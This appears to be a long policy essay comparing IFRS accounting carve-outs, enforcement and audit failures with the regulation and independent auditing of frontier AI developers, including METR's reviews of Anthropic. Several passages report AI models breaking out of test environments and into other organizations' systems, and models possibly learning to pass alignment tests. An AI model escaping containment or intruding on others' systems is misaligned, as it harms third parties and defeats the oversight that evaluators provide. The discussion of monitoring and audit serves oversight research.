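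India began requiring its version of IFRS, called Ind AS, for large companies in 2016. When an Indian company buys a business for 80 whose assets are worth 100 after debts, it generally adds the gain of 20 directly to its owners' stake, whereas under IFRS the gain counts as profit. India also has a different rule for some bonds that companies sell abroad and that investors can exchange for shares. Under IFRS the investors' right to exchange is often a derivative, so the company reports a loss when its own share price rises. Indian companies can avoid this loss. Each Indian standard has an appendix that lists such differences. The largest exception is for commercial banks, because in 2019 the central bank postponed the standards for them without setting a new date.

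Japan has let companies choose IFRS since 2010. Many Japanese accountants disliked its treatment of goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of its identifiable net assets. Under IFRS, goodwill stays on the balance sheet until the company judges that it has lost value, while Japanese rules spread the cost over up to 20 years. In 2015 Japan's standard-setter published a modified version of IFRS that restored the Japanese method and changed one other rule. Companies showed almost no interest in it. Those that wanted foreign investors chose full IFRS, which more than 200 now use, and the others had no reason to leave Japanese GAAP.

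### Disclosed exceptions, hidden exceptions and threats

The harm from an exception depends partly on whether readers can see it and whether anyone has to reconsider it. The EU's most recent carve-out does well on both counts. IFRS 17, the insurance standard, requires insurers to group contracts by the year they sold them, so that profits on old contracts can't hide losses on new ones. In 2021 the EU made this optional for some life insurance in which different generations of customers share the returns. Such contracts make up more than 70% of the EU's life insurance liabilities. EY notes that an insurer using the exemption has to disclose it and may not claim that its accounts fully comply with IFRS as the IASB issued them. Investors can therefore tell which companies use it. The Commission has to review the exemption by the end of 2027, according to the IFRS Foundation's *European Union*.

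The hedging carve-out is much harder to see. Banks that use it say their accounts follow IFRS "as adopted by the EU", but nearly every other listed company in the EU says the same, so readers can't tell from the phrase which banks use the carve-out. No rule requires a bank to say more. Of the 15 respondents who told EFRAG in 2025 what they disclose, most state that they use the carve-out and explain how, others only mention it, and two do not disclose it.

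The Commission had removed text without replacing it, so accountants in each country filled the gap themselves. EFRAG found that French banks and auditors developed a common method of matching hedges to loans made at similar interest rates, that Italy settled its own approach in 2004, and that German guidance was less detailed. Few investors seem to mind. For its 2022 study, EFRAG contacted nearly 100 people who use banks' accounts and received three replies, one of which said that understanding the carve-out was not important. The lack of interest may mean that the carve-out does little harm, or that readers don't know what information they are missing.

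A threat to make an exception can have wider effects than the exception itself, because it can change the standard for every country. The result is not always bad. The 2004 carve-out helped persuade the IASB to narrow companies' option to value their own debt at fair value, which most supervisors thought an improvement. The IASB also withdrew its interpretation on pollution permits after EFRAG advised against endorsing it. But in October 2008, the IASB had only days to respond to such a threat and heard from almost nobody outside Europe.

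### Whether the exceptions were worth it

The best argument for the 2004 carve-outs is that, without them, the Commission would probably have exempted all banks or had no rules on financial instruments when listed companies switched to the international standards. Either choice would have left a much larger gap. Critics called the European version seriously deficient. The official reply, in a question-and-answer document reproduced in Mondo Visione's *IAS 39 Financial Instruments* (2005), was that no member state's own standards had contained any rules on hedge accounting. Even with the carve-outs, European banks followed stricter rules on derivatives than before.

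Critics replied that one exception would invite others. The same document denied this and called the circumstances exceptional. The 2008 threat and the later exemptions for insurers cast doubt on that denial. Still, the EU has left out very little of the standards in more than twenty years. In the Commission's 2015 evaluation, two thirds of those who answered the question thought the system balanced global standards and European needs appropriately, though respondents chose to take part and may not be typical. Some people who wanted more power to change the standards said they had little wish to use it, but hoped that having it would give the EU more influence over the IASB.

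On balance, the exceptions probably helped the standards spread, but this depended on two things outside the EU's control. The IASB kept publishing its unmodified text, and the SEC gave companies a reason to follow it. Deutsche Bank prepares a second set of results because it needs one for the American market. If every large market had accepted its own version and nobody had asked for the original, investors would have learned much less from the name IFRS. Japan's experience suggests the same, since companies that wanted the benefits of the international label did not want a modified version.

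The argument for exceptions is weaker where a country permanently exempts its important companies from the standard. The appendices to India's standards make their differences from the international ones easy to find, but they don't help someone compare an Indian bank with a Spanish one.

### Developers that signed part of the EU Code

In AI, developers can make some of the exceptions themselves. The EU's Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, saying the rest was harmful to innovation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the whole Code.

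The AI Act still binds both companies, and each has to show in some other way that it meets the duties covered by the chapters it did not sign. xAI's choice matters little for catastrophic risks, since it accepted the chapter that covers them. Meta's choice matters more because it can assess in its own way whether a model could help make a weapon, and the result may be hard to compare with reports written under the Code.

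These exceptions are at least public, because the Commission publishes a list of signatories and notes which chapter xAI signed. The list cannot show whether a signatory follows what it signed.

Accounting had a similar problem in the 1990s, when some companies said their accounts followed the international standards "except for" the ones they found inconvenient. From 1998 the IASC let a company claim compliance only if it followed every standard that applied to it. A rule like this for AI would put almost no burden on honest developers, and it would stop any developer from advertising that it follows the Code unless it meets the whole Code or lists what it leaves out.

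### The postponed duties

The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI to fixed dates. The duties for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing were due in August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the rules partly because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply.

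Pressure from companies also played a part. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models. The Commission ruled out a pause, but in November it proposed a delay for high-risk uses. Like the threat of a carve-out in 2008, the campaign changed the rules for everyone, including companies that had prepared on time. The EU kept its timetable for general-purpose models, so the campaign gained the largest developers little relief from rules on catastrophic risks.

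The accounting record gives mixed evidence on whether the new dates will hold. The EU let some insurers wait until 2021 to apply IFRS 9, then extended the delay to 2023 because the new insurance standard was late. That delay ended once the insurance standard was ready. The hedging carve-out did not end on time because it depended on a solution nobody had found. The AI postponement will be closer to the insurers' case if the technical standards arrive by 2027. If they don't, companies will have the same argument for another delay.

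### Research and national security

Permanent exemptions written into the law are the most likely to stay hidden. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. It also excludes models developed solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market, but it does cover testing in real-world conditions.

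Each exemption has a reasonable purpose. A university should be able to study a small model without writing a compliance report, and governments will not publish the weaknesses of their weapons. But a company does not have to announce that it relies on an exemption, so outsiders cannot count the exempt systems the way EFRAG could at least try to count banks.

The research exemption is harder to limit, because frontier developers do much of their riskiest work before release. Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A developer could argue that such a test is research and therefore exempt, and a regulator could reply that once a test reaches someone else's computer, it takes place in the real world. The law is supposed to reveal the dangers of such a model, but the public would probably hear of the dispute only if the developer chose to disclose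 it.

American securities law has a similar exemption for secrecy. The head of a federal agency can, with the president's authority, excuse a company from keeping accurate public-company records on particular national security matters. The agency has to issue a written directive and report each year to the intelligence committees of Congress. Outsiders still can't see what the company left out, but the committees, which have the power to object, know that the exception exists. SB 53 similarly has developers send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models used inside the company. The EU could require similar notice from a developer that relies on the research exemption for a model above the computing threshold, without making the research public.

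## Enforcement and independent audit

A company can depart from an accounting standard without a legal exemption by claiming to follow it, leaving out what it dislikes and hoping that nobody checks, as some companies on the Neuer Markt did. Shares became easier to trade in many countries after IFRS became mandatory there in 2005. Researchers then had to work out whether the improvement came from the new standards or from governments also checking accounts more carefully.

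### Gains in some countries only

Daske, Hail and colleagues (2008), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World*, studied more than 3,100 companies in 26 countries that had to switch to IFRS. Because a whole country usually switched at once, there was no obvious comparison group. They therefore compared these companies with companies in countries that did not require IFRS, and with companies in adopting countries whose own first financial year under the new rules had not yet ended.

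On average, shares became slightly easier to trade. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank by about 6% from its typical level before the switch, and total trading costs fell by about 3%. The cost of capital rose in the year of the switch. It fell (by 0.26 percentage points) only when Daske and colleagues measured the effect a year earlier, on the assumption that investors had reacted in advance.

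The gains appeared only in countries that enforced their laws strictly and gave companies good reasons to be open with investors. The standards themselves also don't easily explain why companies that had chosen IFRS years earlier gained more when it became compulsory than companies that had to switch, since the early adopters' own accounting had hardly changed. One possible explanation is that investors could now compare the early adopters with more companies, but Daske and colleagues found no statistical support for it. Several governments also tightened enforcement and auditing at the same time, which would affect every company in the country. Daske and colleagues therefore warned against crediting the gains solely or even mainly to IFRS.

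### Five countries that changed enforcement

Five years later, Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, tried to separate the two causes. They followed companies in 56 countries from 2001 to 2009 and asked national regulators and partners at the audit firm PwC whether and when enforcement of accounting rules had changed substantially. The clearest sign of a change was proactive review, in which officials choose accounts to read without waiting for a complaint. Five countries introduced it at about the time IFRS became compulsory, including Norway, which is outside the EU but applies its financial market rules.

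| Country | What changed | Early results |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Financial supervisor began proactive reviews in January 2005 | Published violations in 2006; restated accounts in 2007 |
| Germany | Private panel, backed by the financial regulator BaFin, began reviews in late 2005 | About 130 companies a year (15% of those listed), with errors in about a third |
| Netherlands | Market regulator began reviews in late 2005, before the law gave it the task | About 30 companies a year (10%); first sanctions in 2007 |
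| Norway | Financial supervisor took over from the Oslo Stock Exchange in 2005 | About 35 companies in 2006; fines and criminal sanctions in 2008 and 2009 |
| United Kingdom | Review panel stopped relying on complaints, and gained powers and money by April 2005 | 200 to 300 reports a year (about 15% of companies); at most 94 actions in a year |

Christensen and colleagues used the fact that companies' financial years end at different times. A company whose year ended in December completed its first year under compulsory IFRS at the end of 2005, while one whose year ended in June did so six months later. For a while, companies under the new rules and companies still under the old ones were trading side by side. In simplified form, the main equation was:

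log(cost of trading) = a·A + b·B + c·C + company characteristics + fixed effects

The cost of trading is an index of four measures, including the gap between buying and selling prices. A is 1 for a company in one of the five countries once it has completed a year under compulsory IFRS, and 0 otherwise. B and C are defined the same way for companies in the rest of the EU and in adopting countries elsewhere. The fixed effects absorb anything that moves a whole group of countries in the same quarter, such as a stock market boom.

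The estimate of *a* was −0.195 or −0.259, depending on how the equation controlled for trends. Because the equation uses logarithms, these correspond to changes of about −18% (e^−0.195 − 1) and −23% (e^−0.259 − 1). The estimates of *b* and *c* were statistically indistinguishable from zero. For a share with a price gap of 1%, the median in the study, an investor who buys and then sells $10,000 worth loses about $100 to the gap. In the five countries the gap itself narrowed by 17% to 35%, which would reduce that loss to between $65 and $83.

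Good governance alone does not seem to explain the gains in these five countries. Australia, whose enforcement had long resembled Britain's, adopted IFRS without a new enforcement regime and saw no significant gain. Companies that had used IFRS voluntarily before 2005 provided another check, since the mandate barely changed their accounting. In the five countries, trading in their shares improved about as much as it did for companies that had just switched. In the rest of the EU, trading in the voluntary adopters' shares did not improve.

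Some countries adopted IFRS and strengthened enforcement at different times. Sweden, Hong Kong and Turkey adopted IFRS in 2005 or 2006 and strengthened enforcement in 2007 or 2008. Across the adopting countries that made these changes separately, trading improved by about 16% after the enforcement change but showed no measurable gain after IFRS adoption. Japan strengthened enforcement in 2005 without adopting IFRS, and trading there improved by about 15%.

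### What the study could not separate

The five countries adopted IFRS and strengthened enforcement at the same time, so no calculation can divide the gain between the two changes. IFRS might have made the accounts easier to enforce. Other reforms also coincided with these changes, such as Germany's tighter regulation of auditors in 2005. Choosing which countries to list also required judgement. Christensen and colleagues left out Denmark because it already reviewed accounts proactively, though including it made little difference. They measured only how easily shares trade and did not count what the reforms cost companies or governments.

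Mary Barth and Doron Israeli replied in the same issue of the journal with *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement* (2013). They wanted separate estimates for the standards alone, enforcement alone and the two combined. They concluded that the standards had also contributed, and that the benefits were largest where both changes occurred together.

Christensen and colleagues also analyzed their data in that form. IFRS alone had no significant effect, but enforcement alone had a clear one. The extra gain from combining them was significant for the gap between buying and selling prices but not for the index. Across all adopters, IFRS had a significant effect on the index only if each company, instead of each country, counts as separate evidence, and Christensen and colleagues traced this average effect to the countries that had changed enforcement.

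These figures are consistent with Barth and Israeli's view that combining the standards with stronger enforcement works best. They offer much less support for adopting the standards without changing enforcement.

### Adopting the label

*Adopting a Label* (2013), by the same four researchers as the 2008 study, examined individual companies. They reasoned that some companies switch to IFRS as part of a wider effort to be open with investors, while others change little besides the name of their standards. They sorted companies by what else changed around the switch, such as their incentives to report openly and their reporting behaviour. "Serious" adopters had more liquid shares and a lower cost of capital afterwards, but "label" adopters did not. The pattern was similar whether companies had chosen IFRS or had to use it.

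The sorting relies on indirect signs because nobody can observe a company's intentions. A company that is becoming more open may also attract investors for other reasons. Still, the result fits Kvaal and Nobes's finding that companies kept their old national habits under IFRS. Investors seem to have noticed the difference over time, probably because analysts could compare a company's notes with its competitors'.

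An AI developer can adopt a label in the same way, by signing a code and publishing a framework with the right headings while testing its models much as before. This would be harder for readers to notice than it is for investors, who have more comparable reports.

### When auditors depend on their clients

Even in the five countries, regulators read only a fraction of companies' accounts each year, so they relied on auditors to examine the rest. The audited company pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset it.

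The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for work other than the audit. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether Enron was too risky a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. When one of Andersen's own accounting specialists objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen took the specialist off Enron's account. In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for 1997–2000 by almost $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy in December. Andersen, whose staff had destroyed Enron documents, collapsed in 2002.

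Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit and made it illegal for a company's officers to mislead or coerce its auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms.

The audits of Wirecard, a German payments company, failed because of a different kind of dependence. EY, its auditor, relied on Wirecard and its trustees for evidence. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY accepted documents and screenshots as proof of large cash balances in Singapore without asking the bank directly. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the latest accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion of cash. The money did not exist, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

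Germany's review panel, a reform that Christensen and colleagues had counted as a substantial change, did no better. BaFin asked it to examine Wirecard's accounts in February 2019. The panel reportedly gave the job to one person and had no result when the company collapsed sixteen months later. Companies cooperated voluntarily, and the panel could not search offices or seize records. It could find honest mistakes and aggressive accounting, which probably made up most of the errors it published, but it was poorly equipped to find fraud. Parliament transferred the reviews to BaFin from 2022.

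### A proposal for auditing AI developers

Safety reports on AI models have no equivalent of the audit opinion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose one. Independent auditors would have access to non-public material such as model internals, training and governance records, and interviews with staff. They would check whether the developer's safety claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

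Audits would differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, which Brundage and colleagues express as four AI Assurance Levels (AAL):

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. They recommend it as the starting point for all frontier developers.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
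- AAL-3 and AAL-4 demand still more checking. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer. Neither is technically or organizationally feasible yet.

Until the upper levels are feasible, a developer might be able to fool an auditor with edited logs, as Wirecard did with forged bank documents. The proposal protects better against Enron's problem, an auditor too dependent on its client. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, work under standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Brundage and colleagues also want a body like the PCAOB to supervise the auditors, and new ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on developers.

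Unlike financial audit opinions, the findings Brundage and colleagues propose would state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A financial audit covers a year that has ended, but an AI developer may change a model or its safeguards the week after the auditors leave.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are discussing verification and auditing before the science can support them. Developers do not make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of a model, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them.

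Her objection applies to some claims more than to others. If a developer says that it monitored 99% of the sessions in which its AI agents worked on company code, an auditor can count the sessions. If it says that its model would not deceive its overseers, the auditor has no accepted procedure and can only give an opinion. Financial auditors also judge uncertain claims, such as how many borrowers will default, but they have a standard for what counts as adequate evidence.

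### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, has come closest to doing this work. Its pilot assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on its models' risks did not adequately support the company's conclusion about AI that automates research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, much as companies correct their filings after SEC staff send comments.

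Preparing records for an outside reader can turn up errors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which the company's models had entered other organizations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, they noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

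METR's review of 20 October shows what an outside opinion can add. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but more because the models were not yet capable enough than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

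The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review. It redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced better terms for later work, with "employee-like access" for a METR team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require the team to redact some sensitive findings.

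It soon used that right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which kinds of important evidence were missing. Deeper access gave METR better grounds for its opinion but left the public less able to check it. Readers of a financial audit accept a similar trade-off, since they never see the auditor's working papers, but they know which standard the auditor applied, and PCAOB inspectors can read the papers.

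The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. Similarly, a company that must keep its debt below three times its profit could truthfully report "less than three" when the ratio is 2.97, without telling lenders how close it is to the limit.

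### How independent METR is

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators and compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors would treat some such relationships as conflicts of interest.

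Gyges is right about authority. METR is more financially independent than Andersen was, because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August and does not need fees from Anthropic to survive. Its dependence is closer to EY's at Wirecard, since it needs the company's cooperation to see the evidence. METR has still published conclusions that embarrassed Anthropic, so the arrangement has been useful while Anthropic has been willing to continue it, but it hasn't yet been through a serious dispute.

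METR also has to protect what it learns. It reported two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to several developers' secrets would be an attractive target, and developers could cite that risk to justify sharing less.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator also needs employees who feel able to speak to it. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

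The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

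Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. A company may need to punish a careless disclosure even to a trusted evaluator, but the punishment may make other employees afraid to answer that evaluator's questions. Accounting reduces this conflict by making the auditor's access a legal matter. An accountant at a listed company who shows the auditor a contract is helping with an audit that the law requires. SB 53 would not clearly protect an employee who did the same at an AI developer. It protects employees who report dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it does not mention private evaluators.

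### The European Commission's first cases

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose AI model and to evaluate the model, either directly or through independent experts, without the provider's consent.

The first cases may involve Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had already asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, so these cases may show how far the exemption reaches.

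The lack of a finished case so far is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be. Finland published its first violations a year after reviews began, and the Dutch regulator imposed its first sanctions after more than a year. Norway's supervisor wrote to every listed company in January 2005 that enforcement would be stricter and listed the possible sanctions, well before it used any of them.

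### Staff, access and a rule to check against

No jurisdiction yet has the combination that the five countries had in 2005, though staffing is not the main obstacle. The British panel had to choose which of more than a thousand companies to review. There are perhaps one or two dozen frontier developers, so a small office could read every report they file. Iceland, which also strengthened enforcement in 2005 but was left out of the study for lack of share data, used two people for fewer than ten listed companies.

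The skills are harder to find, because developers also want to hire the engineers who can rerun a doubtful evaluation. The EU's AI Office had somewhat more than 125 staff in 2025, and many of them worked on research funding or promoting the use of AI. The office has the strongest legal access to developers' evidence but hasn't yet shown that it can test their claims.

Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical staff to test models, but it can do so only with the developers' agreement and can't fine a developer or order a correction. California can sue over a false statement, but SB 53 does not set up regular reviews of the frameworks and system cards that developers publish. New York's new office has no track record yet. China checks public chatbots before they launch, but mostly for forbidden content.

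METR's position at Anthropic resembles that of the German panel in 2005, which was also a private body that examined companies with their consent. The panel reported errors in about a third of the companies it reviewed, and share prices reacted when it published them. But the panel could refer companies that refused to cooperate to BaFin, which had legal powers. The Commission could take BaFin's role in Europe, since it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It would need evaluators with no obligations to the developer, and contracts that let them give the Commission information they would have to redact from public reports.

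The American developers have promised to hire auditors by the end of December. The companies will choose and pay these auditors, and no American body inspects the work of AI auditors as the PCAOB inspects the work of accountants.

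## Who writes the standards and who pays for them

The auditors whom American developers have promised to hire this month will have to choose their own criteria, because nobody has written a standard for AI safety reports that regulators accept. Accounting had a similar gap in 1973. The committee that began to fill it needed almost thirty years and a complete change in its membership before large governments would rely on its work.

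### From part-time delegates to a full-time board

The IASC was made up of volunteers. Accountancy bodies in the member countries sent delegations to its meetings a few times a year, and the delegates kept their jobs in audit firms, companies and universities. A final standard needed three quarters of the votes, so a few delegations could block it. The easiest way to win their votes was to allow the methods their companies already used, and the early standards contained many such options.

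The International Accounting Standards Committee's early standards let companies choose among accounting methods, which made the standards easy to accept but did little for investors. In 1989 the committee proposed to remove or restrict choices on 29 matters, and in 1993 it issued ten revised standards. Companies could still use last-in, first-out (LIFO) inventory accounting because the German, Italian, Japanese and South Korean delegations voted to keep it. The committee's successor, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), banned LIFO in 2003.

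By the late 1990s most regulators wanted a stronger standard-setting body but disagreed about its form. The European Commission favoured one that represented countries and regions. The SEC wanted a small board of independent experts, like the FASB in the United States, and had great influence because it controlled access to the American market. The IASB, which started work in 2001, mostly followed the SEC's model. It had 14 members, 12 of them full-time, who voted as individuals and not on behalf of a country.

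The argument about representation continued, and the constitution now allocates board seats by region. At the end of 2025 the board had 12 members, including five from Europe and two from the United States, according to the IFRS Foundation. China had no member from September until January, while the two Americans helped write standards that American companies cannot use at home.

### The layers above the board

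The Foundation's Trustees appoint the board's members, raise its money and check that it follows its own procedures, but they have no vote on the standards. Until 2009 they also chose their own successors, which left no formal link to any government. Since then a Monitoring Board of public authorities has supervised the Trustees and has had to approve each new one. Its members come from the securities regulators or ministries of Brazil, China, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with the European Commission and IOSCO. The SEC's chairman, who has threatened to stop accepting IFRS accounts because of the standards board's funding, sits on the Monitoring Board.

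The Monitoring Board can't appoint an IASB member or overturn a standard. It gives governments a say in who chooses the IASB's experts, but the experts set the accounting rules.

The board also has to consult the public, and about every five years it asks what it should work on. For a major project it usually publishes its early thinking, then a full draft with reasons, and normally allows 120 days for comments. Banks got 240 days for the latest proposal on interest-rate hedging so that they could test it on their own data. The members discuss the comments in public, with the papers available beforehand, and then vote. A full board of 14 needs nine votes to approve a standard, and members who vote against it publish their reasons. A committee of 14 outsiders handles questions about how to apply the standards. The board reviews major standards after companies have used them for a few years.

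Anyone can comment, but few people outside the affected companies have time to read a long technical draft. EFRAG had the same difficulty when it asked readers of banks' accounts about the hedging carve-out.

### The budget

The Foundation had an income of £66.1 million in 2025. It keeps separate books for the IASB and for its second board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB).

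| 2025, £ million | IASB | ISSB |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and other national contributors | 13.5 | 14.3 |
| Philanthropies | less than 0.1 | 6.6 |
| Companies, audit firms and others | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Licences, publications and other sales | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Total income | 28.3 | 37.8 |
| Operating costs | 29.6 | 35.1 |

All contributions are voluntary. Some governments pay out of their budgets and others collect the money from companies, as the United Kingdom has done through a levy on listed companies. Most countries that use the standards pay nothing. The Trustees are working on a "fair share" formula, but they cannot make anyone follow it. American law solved this problem for the FASB in 2002 by requiring listed companies to pay it a fee.

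In 2025 the Foundation balanced its books mainly by spending less. Its staff fell from 369 to 321, and the Trustees gave up their fees. It ranks lack of money as its greatest risk.

An independent board also has to worry about what donors expect in return. In early 2001 the Trustees asked Enron for $100,000 a year for five years. According to an email written at Andersen, Enron's auditor, Enron's chief accountant wanted to know whether such a gift would bring access to the Trustees. Enron collapsed without giving the money.

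### Expertise and democratic control

The best argument for this arrangement is that other countries can easily adopt the standards. A government can use them without copying another country's law, and it gets the work of full-time specialists it could not afford to employ. The IASB's simplified standard for small and medium-sized companies, which 85 jurisdictions require or permit, is useful to countries with few accountants. Governments did less well when they tried to write international rules themselves. In 1977 a United Nations expert group proposed accounting standards for multinational companies, but no major market made them compulsory.

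In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argued that private standard-setting only looks like a neutral technical exercise. They said that standards create winners and losers, and that when governments let a private body write them, the companies that can influence that body gain power that once belonged to parliaments. Büthe and Mattli surveyed senior finance managers in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, and found that American and British companies were most successful at getting their views into the international standards. Those companies were used to dealing with a single private standard-setter at home, so they learned of proposals early and knew how to respond. European companies had the advantage in industrial product standards, because each country's national standards body represented its whole industry, while the United States had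 hundreds of competing bodies.

The large audit firms are especially well placed to influence the standards. They supply much of the expertise, have the resources to answer every consultation, and earn fees for helping companies apply whatever the IASB decides. Little of this influence shows up in the IASB's budget. Companies, audit firms and similar donors gave only 9% of its income last year, but a firm can gain influence without giving money by lending specialists or writing the most detailed comment letter.

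Both arguments seem only partly right to me. The survey measured who felt heard, not whether investors got worse standards. Governments also kept a veto, which the EU used in 2004 and threatened to use in 2008. That veto gives voters some protection, but it is crude, since finance ministers mostly use it when their own banks complain.

### The same route for sustainability

In November 2021, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, the IFRS Foundation announced the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The new board would have the same Trustees and the same kind of procedures as the Foundation's accounting board, but it would write standards on risks that are much harder to measure than profit. A bakery, for example, can work out the emissions from the gas in its ovens (Scope 1) and the electricity it buys (Scope 2). It also has to estimate the emissions from growing the wheat,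 milling the flour and delivering the bread (Scope 3), for which it depends on other companies' records. *Beyond the Brussels Effect* (Gadinis and Fregoni, 2025) cites estimates that Scope 3 makes up 75% of an average company's emissions and that only about 10% of companies measure their emissions comprehensively.

The ISSB still issued its first two standards, one on sustainability risks in general and one on climate, in June 2023, only 19 months after the announcement. The board worked this fast because it took over existing material, including voluntary standards for 77 industries and a framework for climate risk that many large companies already used. For measuring emissions, it relied on the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which businesses and civil society groups had been developing since the late 1990s. The board also let companies use estimates where they had no direct measurements.

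By early 2026, 40 jurisdictions had adopted the standards, were in the process of adopting them or used them in some other way. That is a loose category. TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026) lists Chile, Malaysia, Nigeria and Singapore among those that took the text unchanged, although Singapore's regulator was still consulting on its draft in July, according to Umesh (2026), in *Singapore’s ACRA opens consultation on sustainability disclosure rules*. Others changed the text or its legal force:

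| Jurisdiction | What it did |
|---|---|
| Australia | Removed references to industry-specific climate metrics |
| Brazil | Replaced compulsory reporting with "comply or explain" in June 2026, so a company may opt out if it gives reasons |
| China | Added reporting on a company's effects on people and the environment |
| Jordan | Required the climate parts from 2026 and left the rest optional |
| Mexico | Kept the text and added compulsory outside review |
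| United Kingdom | Chose "comply or explain", with direct emissions due from 2028 and Scope 3 a year later |

The United States has been hostile to sustainability disclosure standards. The SEC weakened its own climate disclosure rule before issuing it in 2024, stopped defending it in court in March 2025, and later that year complained that the ISSB was distracting the IFRS Foundation from accounting.

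The EU had gone further than anyone else with its 2022 directive, which covered companies' effects on society as well as their financial risks and applied to some foreign companies with large European sales. Many observers expected it to become the global norm. After complaints about cost, the EU agreed in December 2025 to limit the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, which excluded most of the roughly 50,000 companies originally covered. In April 2026 officials proposed aligning the European rules more closely with the ISSB's. French business and banking groups objected that financial topics would get more weight than others, and the EU dropped the idea within weeks.

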